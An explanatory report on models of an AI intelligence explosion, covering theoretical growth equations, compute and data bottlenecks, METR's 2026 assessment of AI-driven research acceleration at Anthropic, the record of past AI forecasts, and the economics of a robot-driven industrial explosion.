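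Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once machines double the research workforce. His equations reached infinity at a date that depended on spending. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists at the starting price, this took about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11 years, and with a hundredth it took over 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he still thought that at least hundredfold growth was very likely in the 11-year case.

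The table shows what happens to Ord's simpler version if every round takes at least a month, perhaps because a new system can't be trained and tested any faster.

| Round | Computer speed afterwards | Finished after (no minimum) | Finished after (one-month minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3 | 8 | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 16 | 45 months | 45 months |
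| 5 | 32 | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 months | 51.5 months |
| 20 | About 1 million | Two minutes before the end of month 48 | 61.5 months |

The minimum round length does not affect the first five rounds. After that, speed doubles once a month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year. A minimum round length can therefore rule out a singularity, by keeping growth exponential, without making the process slow.

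Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a new generation of chip-printing machines. Others take months, such as designing a better way to train models. An AI can rewrite the software that connects a model to its tools in seconds, but that software is a small part of the whole system. If the model itself stayed the same, the gains from rewriting the software would soon run out.

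### How quickly the rounds have to shrink

In Solomonoff's model, machines double in speed with every round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec examined whether slower improvement would also lead to infinity in a finite time. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in direct proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it grows as the square of knowledge, perhaps because more knowledge brings both better computers and more of them, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

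The same difference appears when improvement comes in rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years, and later rounds get shorter in proportion to the machines' speed. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If the tenth generation is only ten times as fast and the twentieth only twenty times, the total time grows without limit. The loop then completes 82 rounds in the first ten years and about 12,400 in the first twenty.

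In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that in the equation dA/dt = Aᵖ, with A starting at 1, the time A takes to become infinite increases gradually as p falls towards 1. A becomes infinite after one unit of time if p is 2, after ten if p is 1.1, and after a hundred if p is 1.01. It never becomes infinite only if p is 1 or less.

Measurements of AI are much too noisy to show which side of such a fine line a real loop falls on. Ord adds that strong returns over a limited period cannot settle the question anyway, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage. A measure of AI that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on would be finite on every date, though many modellers would infer singular growth from those first three months. Ord suggests requiring companies to report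 how long their rounds take.

### From acceleration to a plateau

If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
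4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

Growth is super-exponential only in the second phase, but the third could be just as disruptive because the growth rate is highest then.

A minimum round length limits how fast capability rises, but not how high it can go. The height depends on ceilings, and Ord lists several:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
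- **Matter and energy.** A later section covers how much of these one star can supply.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Methods.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design running on the same chips.
- **Training data.** An AI may be unable to learn a skill because nobody has recorded the information it needs.
- **The starting point.** The first AI in the loop may have flaws that stop the process early.

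An invention, such as a new kind of chip, would overcome some of these limits. But an intelligence explosion could stop at any of them, so the final system would not necessarily be close to omniscient. Two explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels of intelligence.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a further possibility, that the number of useful facts to discover about nature is limited. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate of knowledge falls in proportion to the share of those facts already known. When people know a thousandth of them, knowledge still grows at 99.9 per cent of its original rate. A distant limit therefore barely slows the early part of an explosion, and is very hard to detect at that stage.

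### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Shorter rounds and faster computers don't necessarily make a machine more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the AI researcher Toby Walsh's example of a dog, which would never beat a decent human chess player however fast it thought.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a simulated society on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the people and their surroundings speed up together, the only change the people notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the people speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, so they should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a small amount of information.

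Intelligence may also have a maximum. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve, however much computing power it has. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter helped to develop a general measure of intelligence that also has a maximum score, based on how well a system achieves goals across all kinds of environments.

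Progress toward a fixed maximum can look like explosive growth if the scale changes. Suppose the best possible score is 1, and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The gains shrink quickly. But if people measure each program by 1 ÷ (1 − score), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect program scores infinity. Ord makes a similar point about the length of tasks that AI can complete. An infinite task length would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

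Hutter doubts that human intelligence is close to the maximum, although he can't rule it out. He notes that in a close competition, a tiny advantage can decide who wins everything. A limit on intelligence would therefore not guarantee a balance of power.

He thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power (a software explosion) was implausible even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this, though, and software has since become far more efficient. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, but this is only partial evidence against him because it doesn't show that greater ability became possible.

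### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research needs computing power for running AI workers, testing ideas and training new models. A company that runs more AI workers on the same chips has less computing power for testing and training. Because a software explosion adds no chips, it depends on whether more thinking by AI workers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

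Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole process. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case implies for fully automated research with a fixed supply of computing power:

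- If σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only that returns to research, r, are above 1.
- If σ is below 1, extra researchers can't raise the pace beyond a certain point. Ideas would have to get easier to find as the field advanced, and in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.
- If σ is exactly 1, the pace has no upper limit, but returns are lower because labour supplies only part of the research effort.

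The last case can prevent an explosion. If labour's share is a third, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only about 26 per cent, and an r of 1.5 falls to 0.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this share and reaches returns below 1.

#### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much computing power each company used per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages.

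The first version counts all research computing power equally. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their costs. This suggests that computing power can readily replace labour, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

Their second version counts only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as people do when they can't replace something whose price is rising. The estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without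 extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant, and the second estimate depends heavily on that. The first estimate is also fragile, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power another way.

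#### How low the speed limit would be

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how fast software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips. The table gives the results, assuming that labour and computing power carry equal weight.

| σ | Maximum pace of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
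| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 (close to an estimate for American manufacturing) | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or above | No limit |

With Whitfill and Wu's alternative figure of 0.89 for σ, the same formula would allow progress about 300 times as fast as today's. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is below 1.

Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing put the limit too low. They come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers more talented or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Factories also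 take years to reorganise around a larger workforce, but AI systems might reorganise a research programme in weeks.

The most important reply is that if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this. Better software also makes the largest models more capable, so an experiment at that level takes as much of the company's computing power as before. Forethought answers that researchers may learn what they need from much smaller models. It adds that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total computing power, so the world could run fewer large experiments.

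This is good evidence that large experiments were not essential. But total computing power grew rapidly throughout those years, so they can't show how research would go if that growth stopped. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. It thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would leave the early stages of an explosion almost unaffected. Some newer work still leaves this problem aside, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models only the replacement of human thought by AI thought.

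A shortage of computing power slows the loop but doesn't limit what it can eventually reach. More chips ease the shortage, so the loop's pace would depend on how quickly companies can build chip factories and power stations.

### Data that machines cannot generate or check

AI can produce its own training data where answers are easier to check than to find. It can write millions of mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass a test. It can also practise in simulated environments that reward success automatically. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours, training only on games against itself.

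In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that these methods could improve AI a great deal. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that self-driving cars have needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. If AI discovered how to learn that efficiently, it might need only a small amount of human data in each new field.

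Even AI systems that learn efficiently need data to learn from. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, told Transformer that much of the knowledge behind AI research is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. It includes knowing which experiments are promising, how to coordinate dozens of projects, and how to run an enormous computing cluster. Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would need more time to find out why.

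Expert help is also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, including some that teach models to resist malicious instructions. Designing that kind requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

Missing data should slow AI research less than it slows most other work. Programs are easy to test, and the experts already work at the companies that want to learn from them. Reed's examples suggest that the missing data will be hardest to get for judging which ideas are worth pursuing and for physically making chips.

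A lack of data can limit one skill while others continue to improve, but only until someone collects the data. For some skills, that could take a long time however fast the AI is. Recording how technicians run a chip factory might take months, whereas finding out which decisions keep a company successful for decades could take decades.

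## What has been measured so far, and how earlier forecasts have fared

The most detailed measurement of self-improvement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

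### How METR reached its estimate

Anthropic gave METR records of benchmark scores, training runs, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. The records covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR did not try these models itself.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

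The unreleased models made a large difference to this result. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which is five months' progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about one point above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Mythos might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and had caught up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not sustain. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so it was probably a much larger model.

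The three later models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued as before.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
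| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The range in the second row is wide because an index of ability has no natural unit. To decide how much better one model is than another, METR has to assume how difficulty is distributed across the test questions, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which assumption is right.

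METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would hide some of Anthropic's real progress in a comparison across companies.

The benchmarks alone therefore show that an acceleration is likely, but they are weak evidence of a doubling. METR's confidence in the larger figure comes partly from evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version. METR says that this was most of the evidence it found informative, so the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they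 make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### What caused the acceleration

AI companies have for years improved their models by training them with more computing power. Anthropic did use more in 2026, but METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, so compute can't explain why progress sped up.

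METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Its use of AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't check this because most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is redacted.

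AI has mainly helped people rather than replaced them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. METR found early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

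The result counts against the view that the growing difficulty of research cancels out whatever AI adds to it. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because, with diminishing returns, other inputs must grow a great deal to produce one. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes about three times as much research effort, and more if ideas have become harder to find in the meantime.

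But a doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. If AECI rises with training compute as Epoch's index does, a straight line on it represents exponential growth, and a line that becomes twice as steep represents faster exponential growth. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep getting steeper. METR's main figure cannot establish this because it compares two average paces, and very different histories can produce the same average.

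| Pace during the first year | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 2 times the old pace and stays there | 2 years' worth | 2 years' worth |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 3 times the old pace | 2 years' worth | 4 years' worth |
| Jumps to 3 times, falls steadily to 1, then stays there | 2 years' worth | 1 year's worth |

A self-sustaining acceleration would look like the second row. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which fits that row, but a year of noisy scores isn't enough to rule out the first row.

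Even a steadily rising pace would leave some doubt about whether the loop was self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also hiring staff and adding chips. A self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without more of either.

METR also looked for the kinds of limit described in the previous section. It found no significant shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits.

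METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says the estimate could be too low, since AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The extrapolation assumes that each gain will continue to speed up the next, which is disputed.

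Anthropic has since decided to slow its own loop slightly by waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. In an essay of 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. The wait adds to what Ord calls the generation time. The three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart, so the delay is noticeable, but it would not stop an accelerating loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the rule exempts safety research, that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety research, and that no outsider can check whether it keeps the rule.

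### When Anthropic said its pace had doubled

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the confidential version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its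 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly, to at least 1.5 in September, in the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later to 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer unreleased models. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

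These statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's estimate. The first condition is also stricter than METR's comparison, because it refers to the fastest rate Anthropic had previously sustained, whereas METR used the average over a period that may have been unusually slow.

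### Public measurements of AI progress

Public benchmarks measure how good AI is but don't show why it is improving. In April 2026, researchers at Epoch AI fitted straight and curved lines to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each line predicted results they had held back. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures.

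They attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one in September 2024, when AI did far less of the research than it does now. Progress can therefore speed up because people discover a better method, without any self-improvement loop. An upward bend in a public chart is weak evidence for such a loop unless other evidence links it to AI's own work.

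METR measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete. It defines length as the time skilled people need, which is a natural unit. In METR's January 2026 table, the length at which a model fails half the time was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. Across all developers, this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had raised the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

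Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, a range that METR considers its present tasks too short to measure reliably. The measure therefore became least precise just as Anthropic's progress seems to have been speeding up. A model that succeeds half the time also needs a lot of supervision. Todd expected the figure for Mythos to be nearer six hours at an 80 per cent success rate.

### What AI companies report about their own research

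Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research Claude does, and reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of it, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

That extrapolation is weakly supported. Claude leads this work under human supervision, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the series covers only six months. The last part of the work to be automated may also be the hardest.

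OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues support the same conclusion, because the agents did not recognise when an approach had failed. This problem would not show up in a count of finished tasks or lines of code.

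#### Staff who say they work 12 times faster

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees voted with emoji in a chat program, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, since someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.

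People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, wording and crude answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

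#### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work. If every project needed fixed amounts of both, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that researchers must now be using more of it in each project, for example by running extra experiments. In a standard economic model that allows this, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work produce about 2.8 times as much research.

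Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, but Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and when code takes little effort to produce, people use it to try ideas they would once have rejected. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. His argument is mainly useful for answering people who dismiss the code figures entirely, because even a much smaller rise in useful code would imply a substantial gain. But his result concerns individual researchers' output, so it does not independently confirm that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Experiments still need computing power, and researchers may learn less from the extra ones than from those they would have run anyway.

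Chan and colleagues, who wrote in September 2026, could not yet cite METR's assessment and relied partly on company figures of this kind.

### Dates for superhuman machines

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. That year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Both were wrong by decades. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more careful in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years away. Moravec's forecast of human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040 also remains open.

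The early failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they provide little evidence about whether the explosion argument is sound. Good could have been right about what an ultraintelligent machine would do and still wrong about when people would build one. He also based his forecast on an argument about machines that did not yet exist. Forecasters now have working systems to study, but they have still made large mistakes.

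#### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. Neither date deserves much trust, because the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year.

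The wording of the question mattered even more. The 2023 survey also asked some respondents a similar question, when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their answer was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the answer to the other question.

AI Impacts also asked researchers directly about an explosion, describing an argument that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, so researchers in the field regarded an explosion as neither a fringe idea nor an established one. Because their answers about dates were inconsistent by decades, their opinion is better evidence that the question is open than of any particular probability.

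#### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI specialists and for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Both groups forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

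Forecasters also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Other recent forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, AI reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans.

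#### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes month by month how an intelligence explosion might unfold. In its scenario, AI helps a leading company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster by early 2026. AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year.

*AI 2027* is detailed enough to be easier to test than most forecasts. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, although most of the events they described were roughly on schedule. But thezvi judges that the doubling METR found in October 2026 puts the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. So *AI 2027* seems to have overestimated AI's abilities in 2025 and underestimated how much AI would help research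 in 2026. The comparison for 2026 is looser, because METR's figure covers all the causes of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas the scenario describes only AI's effect on algorithms.

Its most dramatic predictions are for 2027, so they remain untested. They also require much more than faster progress on well-specified tasks. Forecasters have recently tended to predict success too late on tests with clear answers, such as the Mathematical Olympiad, and too early on the automation of whole jobs, such as radiology. AI research includes both kinds of work. The doubling METR measured is for tasks with clear answers, while fully automating AI research would also require good judgement about which experiments to run.

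## From better software to factories, energy and spaceflight

Even a fully automated AI laboratory produces only software. To gain physical power, AI systems would need machines that can mine, build and transport things, and enough energy to run them. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories, robots and power plants with little human labour, so physical production grows very fast. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that production could double roughly every year even if AI is only as capable as human workers and there is no new technology.

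### Robots that build robots

Today, a new factory is useful only if someone can work in it, and nobody can manufacture workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make workers too, their owners could use most of the output to build more factories, and growth would compound.

Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough and that only the control is missing. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through similar machines. He expects that an AI able to do every computer-based job could also control such machines. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

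To estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, Binder used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He combined them with figures for the machines and buildings each industry uses, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Nearly everything goes into further growth | About 1 year |
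| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of the output goes into further growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than to 1 |

These figures describe an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

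In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with production doubling every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Some bacteria double in under an hour, so physics allows fast copying. But nobody knows how to build a factory that assembles products atom by atom, and thinking alone can't replace the experiments needed to find out. The evidence for Binder's yearly doublings is much better because they need no new inventions.

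Raw materials would probably not stop the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it at the slower pace shown in the table.

A more serious weakness is that Binder's tables record dollar averages for whole industries. They don't show whether an industry depends on a product that only one company knows how to make, such as the most advanced machines for printing chips. If one does, growth could stall until robots learned to make that product. This would delay an industrial explosion, perhaps by years, but wouldn't prevent one.

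Binder thinks regulation would also only delay it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. That is less certain than he suggests, because advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers, so a small group of governments might be able to keep the chips from everyone else for a long time.

The doubling time also affects whether a leader can pull away from its rivals. A country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival if production doubles every year, and about 17 million times as much if it doubles every month.

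### Whether the slowest task sets the pace

Many economists expect much slower growth because of "weak links", the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. If a task makes up 2 per cent of the work in an economy, doing it instantly and for free raises output by only about 2 per cent.

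Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to American data. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines, but the tasks that people still do limit that growth. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton online lecture series, their model allows explosive growth but delays it by 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an early version of the paper, in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

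These dates depend heavily on when automation happens. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate towards infinity in a finite time, despite bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough. Models also have to assume how easily AI can replace people at work. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses one fixed number for this, though its designers expect it to vary between tasks and over time.

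The two sides also measure growth differently, Jones and Tonetti by the value of everything the economy produces and Binder by the quantity of physical goods. If robots made steel a thousand times cheaper, steel would become a tiny part of the economy's value, and most of the rest might be lessons, haircuts and court cases. Growth in total value could then be modest even while steel production doubled every year. The amount of steel matters more for a forecast about space. Weak links can prevent an industrial explosion only if they occur in building machines and power plants.

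Binder responds that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer for the first few years, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, so a much longer explosion would eventually require automating everything.

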